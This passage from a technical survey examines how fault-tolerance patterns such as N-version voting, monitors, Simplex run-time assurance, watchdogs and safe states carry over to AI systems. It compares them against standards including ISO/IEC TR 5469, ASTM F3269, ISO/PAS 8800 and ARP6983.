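Lu and colleagues recommend identical redundant components for AI that may make bad decisions, as well as for faulty hardware. Their entry cites Waymo's duplicate brakes, steering and positioning sensors. Those parts can break at random, so identical spares make sense. But two copies of a trained model that receive the same input will normally give the same answer, so a rule that accepts an answer only when both agree would accept nearly every mistake.

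The multi-model decision-maker is closer to N-version programming. Different models perform the same task, and the system takes the majority answer or accepts only a unanimous one. The entry also covers using different models in different regions. This adds no redundancy if only one model handles each input, because no other model can correct its mistakes.

The meaning of "watchdog" has also shifted. In the ethical sandbox, a "watch dog" limits how long an AI component may run, for example by activating a vision component for only five minutes while a car crosses a bridge. Unlike an ordinary watchdog, it ends the run even if the component is working perfectly. If the component hung after one minute, the sandbox's limit would leave it hanging for another four, while an ordinary watchdog with a one-second limit would react almost at once.

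### Three designs in ISO/IEC TR 5469

ISO/IEC TR 5469 is an international technical report on AI in safety-related systems. India adopted it unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The report's clause on architecture describes three designs that developers can use alone or together. In the first, a monitor can switch to a backup that uses no AI, such as another controller or a device that cuts the power. In the second, a supervisor keeps the model's output within safe limits. In the third, several models process the same input and a voter combines their outputs.

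The monitor may itself use AI, but developers then have to justify that it is sufficiently independent of the model it monitors. TR 5469 also warns that a classifier can give a wrong answer with high confidence, so a monitor that relies on confidence needs careful calibration.

The advice on limits includes a warning that if they are too tight, the model can only imitate the limiter, so there is little point in having the model. For example, a learned speed controller that may choose only speeds between 49 and 51 km/h will drive much like a simple controller fixed at 50. Fixed output limits are also unsuitable for machines that respond slowly, because a permitted command can still carry the machine into danger a few seconds later. For such machines, TR 5469 suggests barrier functions, which mathematically define a region that the machine will not leave. The Simplex architecture uses its recoverable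 set in a similar way.

The evidence for voting is weaker than the guidance suggests. TR 5469 describes N-version programming as training several models independently, so that they are unlikely to be wrong on the same cases. (Its term for the individual models, "simplex models", is unrelated to the Simplex architecture.) But when Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of networks separately on the same images, the networks' errors had a correlation above 0.7.

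TR 5469 suggests making the models more different by using different teams, labelling rules, training data, hardware, sensors and kinds of AI. It does not rank these methods, but Gottschalk and colleagues found that separate training data helped more than small changes to the architecture.

Developers who rely on redundant networks also need evidence that the networks will not fail together. TR 5469 proposes using simulation to show that they have no common-cause failures. Simulation can find such failures but can't easily rule them out. If two networks never fail together in 10,000 independently chosen scenes, developers can be 95% confident only that the networks fail together in fewer than about three scenes in 10,000. That rate may be far too high for a car that processes several images a second. The estimate also holds only if the simulated scenes resemble real ones.

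The document is a technical report, so it provides information but sets no requirements. Part 1 of its planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will set requirements on methods and architectures, among other things, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project page of the German standards institute. These requirements will cover both AI inside a safety function and conventional safety functions that protect a system containing AI. Part 3 will give examples, and the comment period on its committee draft closed on 11 April 2026, according to the status page for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*.

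### Binding rules for a monitor and its backup

The most detailed requirements are in *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21), published in 2021 by ASTM, a US-based standards organisation. ASTM's catalogue lists this edition as active. The standard sets requirements that designers must meet for run-time assurance, the aviation version of Simplex. The committee wrote it with drones in mind but allows for other aircraft.

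The "complex function" is any component that has not gone through accepted aviation assurance, such as a neural network or a part bought from a car supplier. It can also be a person, such as the pilot in the standard's example of a system that prevents crashes into the ground.

Four assured components surround it. An input manager checks incoming data, a safety monitor looks for misbehaviour, one or more recovery functions provide safe outputs, and a switch passes on exactly one output at a time. The designer has to work out where this protection applies:

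coverage = (states where some recovery function works) ∩ (states where some monitor works)

The symbol ∩ means that both conditions must hold. Suppose a delivery drone has two recovery functions. It can hover safely in winds below 10 m/s, and it can release a parachute anywhere above 60 metres. Its monitor works only with satellite navigation. In strong wind, the drone must therefore stay above 60 metres. It must also never fly where tall buildings block the satellite signal, even if a recovery function would work there. The designer must ensure that the drone stays within its coverage.

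ASTM also requires designers to account for every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery. Nesti and colleagues checked their pendulum's current state instead of predicting the next one, which left out part of this calculation. They relied on a cautious estimate of the recoverable set to compensate.

Designers are only advised to achieve an acceptable false-alarm rate and to prevent frequent switching between the complex function and the backup. A recommendation seems too weak for a monitor whose false alarms are dangerous, like the one that blanked the pilots' displays on American Airlines Flight 903.

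Synergistic Simplex raised the question of whether a checker may use the output of an unverified model. Under the standard, the monitor and the recovery functions may use only assured data, but the input manager can accept unassured data, check them and pass them on as assured. A range check would reject a compass heading of 400 degrees but accept a wrong heading of 90 degrees. Lane positions from a learned model would also need to be compared with other measurements, because a wrong position can look plausible.

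ASTM lists faster updates as a benefit of run-time assurance, since a company can improve the complex function after certification with few changes to the approval. This is reasonable if the monitor catches every dangerous action within its coverage, but riskier if it misses some. In that case, an update can make the monitor less effective, as Terrosi and colleagues found.

### Road vehicles and aviation

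ISO's *Road vehicles* (2024), or ISO/PAS 8800, covers AI in mass-produced cars. It addresses unsafe behaviour from random hardware errors, systematic errors and "output insufficiencies". The last category is useful because it covers wrong outputs from a learned component that is running normally.

An August 2024 draft of an ISO document has a chapter on selecting architectural and development measures, with examples, and a later clause on technical safety measures during operation. This structure suggests that manufacturers choose their own patterns and then justify the choice. ISO published the document in December 2024 and marked it for revision on 10 February 2026. The status page lists two preliminary projects for a two-part revision, but both are labelled as abandoned, so the form of the revision is unclear.

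In aviation, SAE and EUROCAE, a European aviation standards body, are jointly writing ARP6983/ED-324. According to SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of committee slides, the document focuses on how to develop a learned component and show that it is good enough, rather than on what to put around it. The first issue covers only supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and only models that stop learning before they enter service. It excludes functions that need an assurance level above C.

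Even with that limit, a Level C learned component could perform more critical functions if regulators let a Level A monitor compensate for it, as existing guidelines allow for conventional software.

The first ballot produced about 1,800 comments. In August 2025, the committee hoped to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* still lists the document as a draft, with a target publication date of 31 December 2026. A separate report on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, is due in June 2027.

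The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The proposal opened for a three-month consultation in November 2025, and a second one was due in 2026, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025).

EASA also classifies AI by the role it leaves to people, which affects the choice of fallback. At level 1 the AI assists a person, and at level 2 it acts under human oversight, so a manual mode switcher may work. At level 3, EASA expects limited or no human intervention in real time, so the system needs an automatic fallback.

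Article 15 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. It lists technical redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans, as one optional way to achieve this. It doesn't specify which faults the redundancy must cover, so a second copy of the same model might count.

### Adoption pattern by pattern

The table lists the catalogues and standards alongside the experiments. "Measured" means that researchers have tested the pattern on AI systems, whether or not it worked well.

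| Pattern | Form in AI systems | Where documented | Measured or proposed | What had to change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-version programming | Several trained models vote | Lu and colleagues; TR 5469 | Measured; often no better than the best single model | Versions differ in data, sensors or architecture, not just in who wrote them |
| Homogeneous redundancy | Identical copies of a component | Lu and colleagues | Proposed for models; established for hardware | Nothing for hardware faults; it cannot correct a model's mistakes |
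| Doer/checker pair | Rules that block or limit a model's output | Heiland and colleagues; TR 5469 | Measured in driving simulators; no collisions in ten runs | The rules judge actions, because few exact rules exist for text |
| Simplex architecture | Run-time assurance with a conventional backup | ASTM; TR 5469 | Demonstrated on a pendulum and a rover | The checker needs trustworthy information about its surroundings |
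| Monitor | Detectors of unusual inputs, uncertainty or forbidden content | Lu and colleagues; TR 5469 | Measured; three monitors together caught 48% of a runway detector's errors | A statistical judgement replaces a fixed rule, so false alarms matter more |
| Acceptance test | Quality gates and language-model judges | Paul and Nandy | Measured on one testbed; gates caught 73% of silent failures | The test is itself often wrong |
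| Watchdog and heartbeat | Signs of life from agents; limits on steps and cost | Kasnesis and colleagues; Yu and colleagues | Heartbeats demonstrated; limits on agents hardly measured | The system has to check for progress as well as activity |
| Safe state | Refusal, handover, read-only mode or pulling over | Lu and colleagues, as the mode switcher; ASTM, as recovery functions | Known mainly from incidents | The safe choice depends on the situation |
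| Retry | Repeated calls to tools and model providers | Sah and colleagues; Li | Measured; recovery reached 97% when every service recognised keys | A program outside the model has to fix the key |
| Circuit breaker and bulkhead | Blocked calls to failing tools; separate resources | Paul and Nandy; Srivastava and colleagues | Measured on one testbed | Breakers need a quality check, and agents need separate histories |
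| Checkpoint and rollback | Restored agent state; earlier versions of data and models | Lu and colleagues; Indykov and colleagues | Estimated from records; a restored state would have been enough in 35 of 95 failed runs | The system also has to remove the false belief |

The patterns for calling tools are among the best tested on agents, but neither Lu and colleagues' product patterns nor Indykov and colleagues' tactics include them. A developer who relied on those two catalogues would not learn that a retry can charge a customer twice. Simplex has the most precise requirements, but the experiments that test it with neural networks are small.

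### Patterns that have hardly carried over

The recovery block has no entry in either of those catalogues or in the architecture clause of TR 5469. It needs an acceptance test and a second version that works where the first one failed, and learned components often lack both. The pattern suits coding agents better, since an agent can run a program's tests, discard a version that fails and write another. Developers who work this way usually don't call it a recovery block, though it is close to one.

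N-self-checking programming would need four models, compared in two pairs, to deliver one answer. Many mistakes would still pass the comparison because models often give the same wrong answer.

The leaky bucket counter depends on a clear fault signal, and a wrong answer from a model rarely produces one. A monitor could supply the signal, but its false alarms would also lower the counter. Suppose the counter starts at 5 and regains one point every 100 answers, and the monitor wrongly flags five answers in every 100. The counter then loses a net four points per 100 answers and reaches zero after about 125, even if the model makes no mistakes. It would need to refill faster, at a rate chosen to match the monitor's false-alarm rate.

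Stricter watchdogs are of little use for language models. A windowed watchdog treats a signal that arrives too early as a fault, but a language model may finish a short answer in one second and a long one in several minutes.

The safety executive seems the most useful of the neglected patterns. When a monitor raises an alarm, an agent may have a payment under way, a half-changed database and several emails waiting, and something has to decide what to stop first. The right order depends on the whole product and on what its users can tolerate, but catalogues mostly describe single components. The nearest equivalent in the standards is the arbitrator that ASTM requires when an aircraft has several monitors. It resolves conflicts between their recommendations and selects a recovery function, for example the one with the lowest risk. An agent would need a similar component that also tracks unfinished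 actions.
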